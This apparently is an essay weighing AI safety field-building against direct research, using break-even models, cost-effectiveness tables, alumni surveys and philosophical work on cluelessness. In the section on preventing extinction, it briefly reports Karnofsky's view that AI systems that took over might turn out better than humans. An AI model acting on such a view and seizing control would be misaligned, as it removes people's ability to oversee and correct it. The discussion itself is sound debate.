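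The lack of a fixed ceiling makes large successes possible, but not necessarily likely. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* takes this into account. Its argument for capacity building (the grantmaker's term for roughly what this field calls field-building) depends on how good one's own direct work would have been and how easily one can persuade equally talented people to join. On the second point, it relies largely on Coefficient Giving's surveys of how people came to work on these risks.

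The evidence on the first point is thinner. For part of 2021, the grantmaker split their time between technical grants and capacity building, then moved to capacity building full-time because it seemed several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. Their judgment is informed by having done both jobs, although they now work for the team that funds capacity building. They now think the opportunities in technical research look much better than they did then, which shows how quickly the comparison can change.

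The piece's boldest claim is that many of the people now joining employers such as Redwood and GovAI would do more good in capacity building. The claim is about *marginal hires*, the people an organisation takes on when it adds a few more posts, so it doesn't imply that Redwood should close. Each of Redwood's first ten researchers may have been worth far more than the next one will be. And when a large employer has many good applicants, less is lost if one of them goes elsewhere than if nobody starts a new programme.

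The grantmaker admits having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, and notes that direct work also builds capacity by showing newcomers that there is something important to do. Running programmes and events also takes people who are entrepreneurial, sociable and good at operations, and someone hired by a research team may have none of these qualities. When the grantmaker put the claim to Shlegeris, he didn't know how many of these hires could do capacity-building work, but thought that those who could should strongly consider it.

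Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field neglects capacity building, but he would mainly like people already doing research to spend more of their time on it. His proposal seems better supported than the claim about marginal hires. It doesn't require a good researcher to become a mediocre founder, and it fits the grantmaker's own observation that programmes often work by letting newcomers talk, ideally one-on-one, with people who know the field.

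### How much time recruiting needs

A small calculation can test the grantmaker's reply on short timelines, that newcomers often do useful work within a year. Suppose that $T$ years remain in which safety work can make a difference. A researcher gives up $c$ years of work to recruit someone equally good, who then needs $d$ years to become useful. If $p$ is the chance that this person would not have joined anyway, recruiting is worthwhile when

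$$p\,(T - c - d) > c.$$

Suppose recruiting someone takes three months, training takes one year, and there are even odds that the person would have joined anyway. Recruiting is then worthwhile if more than 1.75 years remain, or more than 3.75 years if training takes three years. The grantmaker's reply is therefore a good one for anyone who expects to have several years, if the quick cases are typical. The grantmaker reports many quick cases, which is a weaker claim than saying that the average newcomer is quick.

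If a new organisation takes a year to get its programme running and the first participants take another year to become useful, the programme contributes nothing for those two years, however many people it attracts. Short timelines therefore weaken the claim about marginal hires more than they weaken Greenblatt's suggestion, since an experienced researcher can start mentoring somebody next week.

The commenters disagreed about how newcomers would be useful. The one who doubted that half of them would ever catch up with AI at research accepted that this applied much less to policy and communications. Another expected donors from Anthropic and wider public concern to bring far more money into AI safety very soon. People and projects worth funding would then be scarce, and programmes take time to produce them, so this commenter wanted to start at once. That is a decent reason to hurry even if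 powerful AI is some way off, though it depends on the money arriving.

### Spreading effort across the field

Hendrycks and Woodside also want the field to spread its effort over many kinds of work. A single researcher may do best to specialise in whatever looks most valuable, but if all researchers do this and agree on what that is, the whole field fails if that one approach fails. Hendrycks and Woodside compare this to putting all one's savings into a single investment. Their example of the mistake is the safety community's early concentration on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. Some early researchers thought this was the most likely route to advanced AI, and few of them worked on the other deep-learning methods that the wider field was developing.

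One reader thought the comparison with finance was wrong. Investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance because they would hate to lose everything. Someone who wants to make a catastrophe less likely has no similar reason to make that trade. Suppose the risk is 20%, and one plan is certain to reduce it to 18%, while another has even odds of reducing it to 15% or doing nothing. The second plan leaves an overall risk of 17.5%, so it is better despite being less certain to work.

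The reader seems right about this, so the recommendation needs other support, some of which can come from diminishing returns. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that the factors behind safety multiply. If a technique prevents 80% of dangerous failures and a tenth of developers use it, it prevents about 8% of failures overall, assuming all developers are equally likely to have them. Improving the technique to 90% would raise this to 9%, while persuading another tenth of developers to use the original version would raise it to 16%. In a field where nearly everyone is improving techniques, a few people could therefore do more good on average by working on adoption, and this argument doesn't depend on variance.

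The other good reason to spread safety researchers across different approaches to AI is to gain information. Nobody knew in advance which approach would win. If a few more researchers had worked on the alternatives, they could have noticed sooner that these were doing well and taught the others. Hendrycks and Woodside mention this benefit, and it explains what went wrong with reinforcement learning better than the analogy with savings does.

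But returns don't always diminish. The same reader pointed out that research is very hard to do alone, so the first few people to join a small area may each add more than the one before. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might also reduce risk only once it is fully mature. In that case, the field should concentrate on the approach most likely to get there. Individuals differ too, and this reader was much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried. Someone choosing a job can use the portfolio argument to ask what the field is short of, which could just as well be engineers as recruiters.

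### The billionaire who funded safety research

The billionaire in TW123's comment was Sam Bankman-Fried, who made his fortune by founding the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. An exchange does nothing to make AI safer, so all the benefit came from what he later did with the money. Four months after the comment, FTX collapsed amid a massive fraud.

The indirect effects were very large, though some were bad, so the collapse doesn't refute TW123's claim about the size of such effects. Projects that had counted on FTX's money lost it. *My reaction to FTX*, written in the week of the collapse, expresses worry about how to fill the funding gap for causes such as pandemic prevention. It also says people had been too quick to trust those who hadn't earned it, and describes the result of such wrongdoing as "mass destruction of trust". The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who thinks capacity building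 has done far more good than harm overall, names Bankman-Fried's actions among the substantial negatives.

TW123's example included only the research that the money paid for. It also described someone who had succeeded, at least so far, and most people who set out to become billionaires for the good of the world don't. A fair estimate of that path in 2022 would have included the founders who went broke and the small chance of something much worse.

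It is hard to say how small this chance is. In the discussion of *How could we have avoided this*, one commenter didn't know the real rates but wouldn't have been surprised if 30% of cryptocurrency exchanges failed and 5% were fraudulent. If 5% are fraudulent, and a fraud does ten times as much harm as an honest exchange's donations do good, the expected benefit is $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.45$, ignoring ordinary bankruptcies. That is less than half of what one gets by counting only the donations. If a fraud does twenty times as much harm as the donations do good, the expected benefit is negative. Another commenter thought it was hindsight to say that someone should have investigated this particular fraud, because many other things also had a small chance of going badly wrong and nobody could have watched them all. That may excuse people for not predicting the fraud, but they could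 still have allowed for the chance that a very new fortune in a risky industry would end badly.

People who use FTX as proof that indirect effects do more harm than good are making TW123's mistake in reverse, since they picked the example because it failed. One case can't show how often donors turn out to be frauds. It's also unclear whether FTX's own effect on AI risk was bad overall. Its money paid for some research, and in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey seven of 329 people still named its philanthropic arm among the four main influences on their careers. These benefits are hard to weigh against the lost trust. The case is also a poor guide to other indirect work, because much of the damage came from a fraud at a company that held its customers' money. A training course doesn't hold customers' money, though it might recruit the wrong people or teach them the wrong things.

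## The case that indirect effects cannot be weighed

Some people in AI safety agree with TW123 that indirect effects are often very large, but don't think anyone can tell whether they do more good than harm overall. A funder who worries that a course will recruit the wrong people can try to estimate how often this happens and subtract the harm from the good, but these people think such calculations are hopeless. If they are right, the size of indirect effects is no reason to prefer one project to another.

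### Slightly better than even odds

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, holds a mild version of this view. In July of that year, Rob Wiblin asked him in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* whether anyone could be fairly confident that a well-defined safety project was good overall. Wiblin suggested odds of 60 to 40, or perhaps only 51 to 49, and Karnofsky thought they were worse than even the lower figure. As people learn about considerations they have missed, he expects the chance of doing good to look more like "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive number.

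He applied this to direct work too. One of his examples was that research into detecting and preventing scheming by AI systems could do great harm if it drew people away from a more effective approach.

Karnofsky thinks the difficulty is partly specific to AI. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI some group is usually working against whatever one is trying to do. But he thinks the time scale matters more. People who go into AI safety often hope to improve the next several billion years, and someone who judged malaria nets by their effects on all future generations would also end up close to even odds. When Wiblin suggested looking only 20 to 50 years ahead, Karnofsky agreed that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for smaller aims.

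Karnofsky works on AI anyway because the stakes are so high. Suppose an AI project will do either $S$ units of good or $S$ units of harm. If the chance of good is 51%, its expected value is $0.51S - 0.49S = 0.02S$. A safer project with a 90% chance of doing one unit of good and a 10% chance of doing one unit of harm has an expected value of 0.8. The AI project is better if its stakes are more than 40 times as high. If its chance of doing good is only 50.1%, the stakes must be more than 400 times as high. This fits Karnofsky's conclusion that AI is probably the most important problem to work on, but not by "orders and orders of magnitude". He wouldn't advise someone with an incredible opportunity in farm animal welfare to drop it for a mediocre AI job they didn't like.

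The calculation favors entering the field only if ε is above zero. A commenter on *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, which discusses Karnofsky's remark, pointed out that it would be hard to measure such a small number, or even to know that it isn't negative. If the chance of doing good were 49.9%, the same calculation would favor staying out of the field, and would do so more strongly as the stakes rose.

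Karnofsky is more optimistic about the field as a whole. He thinks doubling all kinds of safety work would have better than 51-to-49 odds of doing good, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If 1,000 independent projects of equal size each have a 51% chance of doing good, there is about a 73% chance that more of them help than harm. With 10,000 projects, it is about 98%.

But the projects aren't independent, and some of Karnofsky's deepest doubts apply to all of them. For instance, he isn't sure that keeping humans in control of AI would be good for the universe in the long run. If there is a 40% chance that this shared aim is mistaken, adding more projects that pursue it won't raise the chance of a good result much above 60%.

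### Why Jesse Clifton stepped down

Jesse Clifton took the argument further and left his job leading the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on *s-risks*, meaning risks of suffering on a vast scale. In early 2025, he wrote in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* that he had become increasingly convinced "that we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risks. By this he meant that nobody can say whether such work should be expected to reduce total suffering or increase it. He thought the same was plausibly true of attempts to improve total welfare.

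For six years Clifton had thought reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world, and he described giving up that hope as a real loss. He stayed on part-time to help with the transition and took a second part-time job at Polaris Ventures, where he led grantmaking on animal welfare and helped with grants on AI. He considered animal welfare more likely to be worthwhile by his own standards, but he thought cluelessness might undermine it too.

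The other researchers on the organisation's conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that they were probably unaware of many important considerations. They were still convinced the work should continue, and planned to take these problems into account when choosing a new strategy. The announcement doesn't explain why they thought the arguments were insufficient.

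Clifton's reasons are related to Karnofsky's, and *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* describes them as similar. But Karnofsky still has a slightly favourable best guess and acts on it, while Clifton thinks the evidence doesn't support a guess in either direction. He is describing *cluelessness*, or having no non-arbitrary basis for judging which of two acts has the better total consequences.

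### Unknown effects that cancel

The philosopher James Lenman gave the idea its name, cluelessness, in a 2000 paper attacking consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), he argues that many acts affect who will be born, so their foreseeable consequences are only "a drop in the ocean". If rightness depends on all the consequences, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we obviously can tell, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

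The MIT notes discuss avoiding this problem by using "consequences" more narrowly. In ordinary speech, we often treat someone else's free choice as breaking the chain of causes. If a shop sells a steak knife and the buyer stabs someone, we don't usually call the stabbing a consequence of the sale. But this narrower use would rule out nearly every second-order effect in AI safety. We couldn't credit a course with its graduates' research or blame a company for a race it started. The notes suggest that this may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism.

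A forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. This may save consequentialism as a moral theory, but funders still have to decide which interventions to support.

Greaves offers more practical help, but first she rejects two ways of playing down distant effects. One is the idea that they fade like ripples on a pond. (A commenter on Clifton's announcement similarly claimed that counting only the first 100 years or so gives a good approximation.) Her example of the old lady crossing the road counts against the idea of fading effects, because the act affects the identities of more people with each generation.

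We cannot assume that an act's good and bad indirect effects will cancel out. If an act has $n$ independent effects, each equally likely to be worth $+1$ or $-1$, the typical size of their total grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 such effects, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, which is far more than the value of helping someone across a road.

Greaves proposes comparing the expected consequences of acts instead of their actual ones, so that unknown effects cancel out when they are equally likely to follow from either act. She calls this kind of uncertainty *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

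This makes Karnofsky's figure less alarming than it sounds. Suppose an act does one unit of good for certain and then has even odds of doing another 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. It has a 50% chance of turning out well, but its expected value is still one unit of good. Greaves thinks nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another, but this doesn't prevent us from choosing well as long as the unknown effects are symmetrical.

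Greaves's argument relies on some version of the *principle of indifference*, which requires equal credence in possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. In its general form, the principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf we can't see, the principle seems to give a red cover a probability of one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one tenth if we list ten possible colours. She answers that the principle needs restricting, but that we can't do without it. Statisticians rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials, for example.

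### Reasons on both sides

*Complex* cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to think one act will have better long-term consequences, specific reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is malaria nets. They save children's lives, which probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical, and Greaves thinks it would be a mistake to assign each side 50% merely because the debate is unresolved.

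*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. In AI safety, however, cases that look complex are easy to find. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the Center on Long-Term Risk researchers who came to agree with Clifton, collects several in a post called *Quotes*. One is from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. If only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, it is easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them, so people should be less likely to lose control of the technology. But it also leaves enormous power with a small group, and history suggests that this goes badly.

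To represent this sort of uncertainty, Greaves suggests *imprecise credences*. Instead of a single probability, a person has a range of them, and one act is clearly better only if it has the higher expected value across the whole range. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, work through an example adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can either pay for malaria nets, which are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, or grant a wish to a sick child, which is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't. If the donor grants the wish, the probability of running out is 0.3, so the expected value is

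$$1 + 0.3(-100) + 0.7(50) = 6.$$

If the donor pays for nets, population growth might raise this probability to some value $p$, which could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected value is then

$$10 - 100p + 50(1-p) = 60 - 150p,$$

which runs from 15 down to −60. The nets are better if $p$ is below 0.36 and worse if it is above. The donor's range includes both kinds of value, so neither gift is better overall, even though the nets are ten times as good for the children. A range from 0.3 to 0.4 would be enough to cause the same problem.

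The same thing can happen with a law that restricts advanced AI to a few companies. Suppose the law cuts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control by a tenth, but adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad seizure of power. It reduces the total risk if the chance of losing control was above 10% to begin with, and increases it if the chance was lower. In a passage included in *Quotes*, Wiblin notes that similarly well-informed people put this chance anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. The law would add almost one percentage point of total risk if the lowest estimate is right, and remove four if the highest is.

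One person's range can be narrower than the range of expert opinion. Someone who has studied the arguments and settled on 20% to 40% should support this law. But someone whose range is 5% to 20% can't say whether the law is good or bad, because its effect could be anywhere from increasing the risk by half a point to reducing it by a full point. Adding a small benefit does little to settle the question. If the law also removed 0.3 points of some unrelated risk, it would still be somewhere between 0.2 points worse than no law and 1.3 points better.

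A slight advantage for one option would settle a tie, but it wouldn't resolve cluelessness. Greaves compares a tie to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Most of us would just pick one. She thinks complex cluelessness is more deeply uncomfortable, perhaps because there is no definite fact about which options are permissible.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

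DiGiovanni adds that even a favourable estimate might leave out the most important effects. In *Quotes* he doubts that anyone can weigh the known ways safety work could backfire against its benefits without "making an arbitrary call". He then asks whether people have allowed for the downsides and upsides they haven't discovered yet.

Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues use a single entry, the *catch-all*, to represent everything the decision-maker hasn't thought of. They see no principled way to give it a precise probability, so they recommend a wide range. Suppose the known effects of a fellowship are worth between 2 and 6 units, and the unknown ones could be worth anything from −10 to 10. The total then lies between −8 and 16. Even if the organisers measured the known effects perfectly, they still wouldn't know whether to run the fellowship.

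This seems less convincing than the argument about laws and power. If people have no idea what the undiscovered effects are, they have no more reason to expect bad ones from running the fellowship than from cancelling it. That sounds like simple cluelessness, in which the unknown effects cancel out. Kollin and colleagues would presumably answer that having no basis for assigning probabilities is different from having a basis for assigning equal ones, and it is hard to say who is right.

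We would have reason to expect the unknown effects to be bad if every consideration discovered so far had counted against safety work. In Karnofsky's experience, though, the estimated chance that an intervention is good moves closer to 50% as people learn more. This suggests that early enthusiasm was exaggerated, but not that the work is harmful, because an estimate can keep approaching 50% without ever crossing it.

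### Acting on a best guess

Many people would tell the funder to make a best guess and act on it. Greaves says this reply may turn out to be correct. On this view, a rational person settles on some probability, by whatever means, and then chooses the act with the higher expected value. Two people with the same evidence might choose differently, but both would be able to decide.

Everyday decisions give the reply some support. Greaves points out that choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all involve good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make these decisions without much distress. She concludes that people who feel paralysed about charity are either overreacting or responding to something her account has missed. A participant in a forum discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's “Maximal Cluelessness”* thought that the arguments would also make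 us clueless about our own interests, but still had no intention of walking into the road without looking.

Crossing a road isn't a very good comparison. Being hit by a car would clearly be bad for nearly everything a person wants for themselves, and the effects would last at most a few decades. Someone trying to improve the next billion years has to consider effects over a far longer period, and never finds out whether their earlier guesses were any good.

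Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that even if we can't predict where a single act will lead, we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. This works well against Lenman, but it requires evidence about which patterns do better. We have plenty of that evidence for vaccination but none yet for steering a civilisation through the arrival of superhuman AI.

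Greaves herself doesn't think cluelessness defeats the case for work on AI risk. Kollin and colleagues quote a 2021 paper in which she and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range of views about such work includes a probability function on which it saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation, or one life per $100,000. Kollin and colleagues call this unjustifiably confident. Their criticism seems fair, because a minimum of 0.001 lives rules out every view on which the work does harm, and the two sides disagree about whether to rule those views out.

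People who refuse to guess still have to choose. Clifton had to take some job after stepping down, and Kollin and colleagues agree that either gift in their example is permissible if one counts all the consequences. So even by their standards, a person who acts on a best guess does nothing wrong. But that guess is a much weaker basis for telling other people that they ought to give up their careers for the same cause.

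### Setting the unknown aside

Another reply is to decide by the known benefits. In a forum exchange about s-risks, one participant thought that if a project directly reduces an important s-risk, and all anyone can say about its second-order effects is that the world is complicated, one should definitely do it. Michael St. Jules answered that real cases were different, because there might be specific trade-offs between different s-risks, or between s-risks and extinction, and the uncertainty about these could outweigh the known benefit. St. Jules would ask whether a reasonable person could disagree about the overall result, and would assume so until somebody had worked through the details.

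The two were partly discussing different problems. The first was describing simple cluelessness, in which the known benefit should decide, while St. Jules was worried about complex cluelessness. St. Jules also said that effects don't deserve different treatment just for being direct or indirect, but later allowed that longer causal chains are more fragile and perhaps deserve less weight. If so, direct effects might outweigh indirect ones after all, because we can estimate them better.

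Kollin and colleagues turn the intuition behind the first participant's reply into a theory called *bracketing*. In their preferred version, one finds the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom it is clear which option is better in total, and bases the choice on them alone. In the donation example, the two children form such a group, since the nets are worth 10 to one and the wish is worth 1 to the other. Adding the future would make the comparison unclear, so the donor leaves it out and pays for the nets.

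Bracketing can rank options in a circle. Suppose option A is slightly better than B for people alive today, and B is slightly better than C, but nobody can compare the effects of A and B, or of B and C, on the future. Bracketing then favours A over B and B over C. But if C is clearly much better than A for the future, and for everyone taken together, bracketing also favours C over A. Kollin and colleagues argue that people who use bracketing can avoid being led round such a circle and ending up worse off, though Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that they have found the best way to apply it to a series of choices.

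Bracketing sorts effects by who benefits and what we can know, regardless of whether they are direct, so it is not a formal basis for MathiasKB's advice, though it may look like one. If the organisers of a course could show that their graduates make people alive today safer, we would count that indirect benefit under bracketing. We would leave out the direct effect of a research project if nobody could tell whether it would make the affected people better or worse off. Bracketing can also give no answer if several suitable groups favour different options.

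Kollin and colleagues think bracketing generally favours work with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the far future, since we tend to be less clueless about the near term. Someone using this method to choose a safety project might therefore fund malaria nets instead. But AI safety work could also benefit people alive today, many of whom would be among the victims if advanced AI killed everyone within a few decades. A project that reduced the chance of this by one in a million would save about 8,000 of them in expectation, without counting anyone born later.

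So bracketing could still support work on AI safety, provided that we can tell which projects reduce the risk. DiGiovanni doubts that we can tell even this without an arbitrary judgement. His doubt is more plausible for a law that concentrates power than for a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon, although the filter might have unwelcome effects too.

### Whether preventing extinction is good

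Some people hope to avoid these problems by choosing an aim that is good on almost any view, most obviously preventing extinction. Extinction is also a *lock-in* event, one that fixes the course of the future, so its effects are unusually easy to predict. Kollin and colleagues reply that knowing the value of an event doesn't tell us how our actions change its probability. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

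Karnofsky also doubts the value of preventing an AI takeover. He thinks AI systems that took over might turn out better than us, or that preventing a takeover might leave power with humans who are more likely to cause suffering deliberately. Clifton, who judged s-risk work by total suffering, doesn't consider preventing extinction obviously good either. If humanity survives, the future could contain far more happiness, but also suffering on a scale that extinction would have prevented.

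Karnofsky calls keeping options open a bad concept in policy, though it might seem a safer aim. Giving a government the option of controlling AI isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power later or how they will use that option.

These doubts apply to direct work as much as to indirect work. If surviving might be worse than extinction, a technique that reliably prevents extinction is no safer than a course that trains people to develop such techniques. Cluelessness about the far future therefore can't justify preferring direct or indirect work, and MathiasKB's advice needs a different justification.

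The doubts about value matter much less to someone who aims to stop AI from killing people in the next few decades. They have already decided that these deaths would be bad, and only need to know whether a project makes them less likely. That can still be very hard to tell, but some of the evidence will come in time to be useful. A funder can find out whether a course's graduates went into safety research or took jobs making AI more powerful, and can stop paying for the course if too many took those jobs.

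## Whether field-building multiplies safety work

Even if most of a course's graduates went into safety research, the course might have left the field with less research than it would otherwise have had. Some graduates would have entered the field anyway, some took jobs that equally good people would have filled, and the organisers could have spent the time on their own research. The argument from scale therefore depends on the *multiplier*, which is the number of additional units of direct work that result from one unit of indirect work. If the multiplier is below one, the organisers would have contributed more by doing direct work themselves.

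### Breaking even

Call the number of participants $N$. Some share $e$ of them enter the field only because of the programme. Of the posts they take, a share $f$ would not otherwise have gone to anyone as good. Let $a$ be their ability at research relative to that of the programme's staff, and let $y$ be the number of years they work, discounted because later research may be worth less. The programme then adds

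$$R = N \times e \times f \times a \times y$$

years of research. If the staff gave up $S$ years of research to run it, the multiplier is $R/S$, and the programme breaks even when $R = S$.

Take a programme with 30 participants, a tenth of whom would not otherwise have entered. Half of their posts would have gone to someone equally good, they are 70% as able as the staff, and each does three discounted years of work:

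$$30 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 3 = 3.15.$$

If the programme used four staff years, the field lost almost a year of research. If the share of participants who would not otherwise have entered the field is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the programme adds 9.45 years of research and the multiplier is about 2.4. The break-even share is roughly 13%, or four people out of 30. All 30 might become safety researchers in both cases, so a funder can't tell from even a perfect placement rate which programme they paid for.

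Four staff years is only a rough estimate of the research the programme displaces. The figure is lower if the organisers would have made poor researchers, and higher once mentors' time is counted. If a mentor spends two hours a week with each of the 30 participants for ten weeks, the total is 600 hours, or 0.3 of a working year. If an hour of a senior researcher's time is worth five hours of a typical staff member's, mentoring displaces the equivalent of another 1.5 staff years, and the programme needs to produce 5.5 years of new research to break even.

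The formula also multiplies averages, so it could overstate the programme's effect if the people who most needed the programme are the weakest researchers. A course might change the careers of its least promising participants while giving the best ones only an extra credential.

### The 2023 models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that Hendrycks leads, tried to quantify these effects for seven programmes. It measured them in *quality-adjusted research years*. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make models hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs.

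*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a simple example. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who did would start in two years and work for 58 years, and the programme would lead them to choose a relevant research topic instead of an irrelevant one. The expected gain per student is therefore $0.02 \times 58 = 1.16$ quality-adjusted years, so the programme produces 11.6 in total, or 58 per million dollars.

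The full calculation lets most of these quantities change over a career:

$$\text{years per participant} = s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt.$$

$s$ is a weight for the kind of researcher, and $a$ is ability, this time relative to the average machine-learning researcher. The integral combines time spent on research, the topic's relevance, productivity, a discount for later work, and the chance of still being in AI. The modellers counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. They calculated the result with and without each programme and took the difference.

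| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
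| Prize competition for professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The two rows for funding a scientist or PhD student directly represent direct work, and the assumptions behind them favour it. The modellers assumed that the person funded was ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher, and that the money moved them from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Even so, five of the seven field-building programmes did better than funding the PhD student, and four did better than funding the scientist.

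I doubt anyone at the Center believed the figure of 29,000. It comes from a social event, costing about $15 a head, at a large machine-learning conference. The modellers assumed that attending would shift each guest's research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards, and they added up that shift across a roomful of people, some of them professors. Nobody had measured the shift. The benefit is proportional to it, so if the true shift were 170 times smaller, the party would be no better than funding the scientist. A funder also couldn't spend a million dollars this way, because busy professors will attend only so many parties.

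The modellers called their inputs "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone", and had not discussed the figures for the Atlas Fellowship with its key organisers. They also counted only technical research, so a course that produced a brilliant legislator would get no credit for it.

### What a later year is worth

Inputs concerning time lowered these totals the most. Before the modellers allowed for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount on later work, their estimate for the undergraduate stipends was 18,000 years per million dollars, about 50 times the final figure. The estimate for the Atlas Fellowship, which had the youngest participants, fell by a factor of about 70.

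The *research discount rate* is how much less a year of research is worth if it begins next year instead of now. The Center used 20%. A research year eight years from now is then worth $0.8^8$, or 0.17, of one today, so one research year today is worth about six then. Eight years is roughly how long an undergraduate about to start their third year would take to finish a PhD. But safety research might become more useful as AI systems advance. If each year's delay makes research 20% more valuable, one research year today is worth only $1/1.2^8$, or 0.23, of one eight years from now.

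The choice of discount rate matters much more for comparing students with professionals than for comparing student programmes with each other, since most student programmes take about as long to produce results. A high rate also limits how much a long career can add. At a discount of 20% a year, someone who starts work a year after a course contributes 2.95 discounted years over a six-year career, about the three years in the example above, and only four over a 40-year career.

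The Center's main argument for the discount was that a new research area often grows exponentially at first, so a person who joins early can attract many others. If interpretability had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. This is an odd argument to make for field-building, because it values early research partly for its own indirect effects. It also weakens as a field gets crowded. A better reason for the discount today is that there may be little time left. In a survey of 59 people before a 2026 summit on existential risk, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2033. Anyone who agrees should discount a first-year undergraduate's future research quite steeply, unless they expect people to have a lot of useful safety work to do after that point.

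### What graduates report

Coefficient Giving's surveys are the main evidence that programmes influence careers. In 2020 and 2023, it asked people who were doing valuable work on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had led them there. Respondents could name any influence, including a partner or curiosity. In 2023, 60% listed a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding among their top four influences. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and a series of effective altruism conferences (12%).

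These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that careers are too chaotic for anyone to influence. They are much weaker evidence about $e$, because the survey started with people who had already entered the field or looked likely to. It doesn't show how many others went to the same meetings and chose other careers. And a student who would have found AI safety anyway is especially likely to join a university group, enjoy it, and mention it in a survey five years later.

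MATS asked about the counterfactual more directly in a 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, to which 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, though more than a third of that 78% were working independently rather than as employees or interns. The share among all alumni surveyed would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90% if all of them were.

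The same share, 78%, said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Unfortunately, MATS combined the two answers, and "possibly" might mean one chance in ten. Several alumni described larger effects. The founders of Timaeus, a research organisation, thought something like their research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that the programme brought it forward by more than a year.

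In the same survey, some 30% of alumni said they would have come without any stipend. An evaluation specialist who audited the field's training programmes in 2026 took this as a sign that many participants were keen enough to have become safety researchers without the programme. That may be right, but people will also work unpaid when they expect to benefit greatly from a programme. The answer is some evidence that participants were highly motivated, but it doesn't indicate whether they had another way into the field.

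MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. It warns that people with successful careers are more likely to respond, so it treats the results as an upper bound. When it asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills contribute to the multiplier by adding to the research that the field can do. A stronger CV may only help someone get a job that another candidate would otherwise have got, although it also makes it easier for the employer to find a good candidate.

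### Eight people out of 101

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an outside assessment that came closer to estimating $e$. The directors of the assessing firm were alumni of the camp, but the assessors looked at publication records as well as asking people's opinions. Of 101 participants in three online camps, 21 had published nothing on AI or its safety beforehand and did so afterwards, not counting their camp projects. The assessors then removed those who already had research experience in related fields, which left eight people (7.9% of participants) whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

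In the accompanying survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If the camp wasn't pivotal for any of the people who didn't reply, the share is 1.6% of the whole group of 249. The assessors settled on 5–10%, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. They had expected nearly everyone to be on the way to AI safety already, and were surprised to find clear exceptions.

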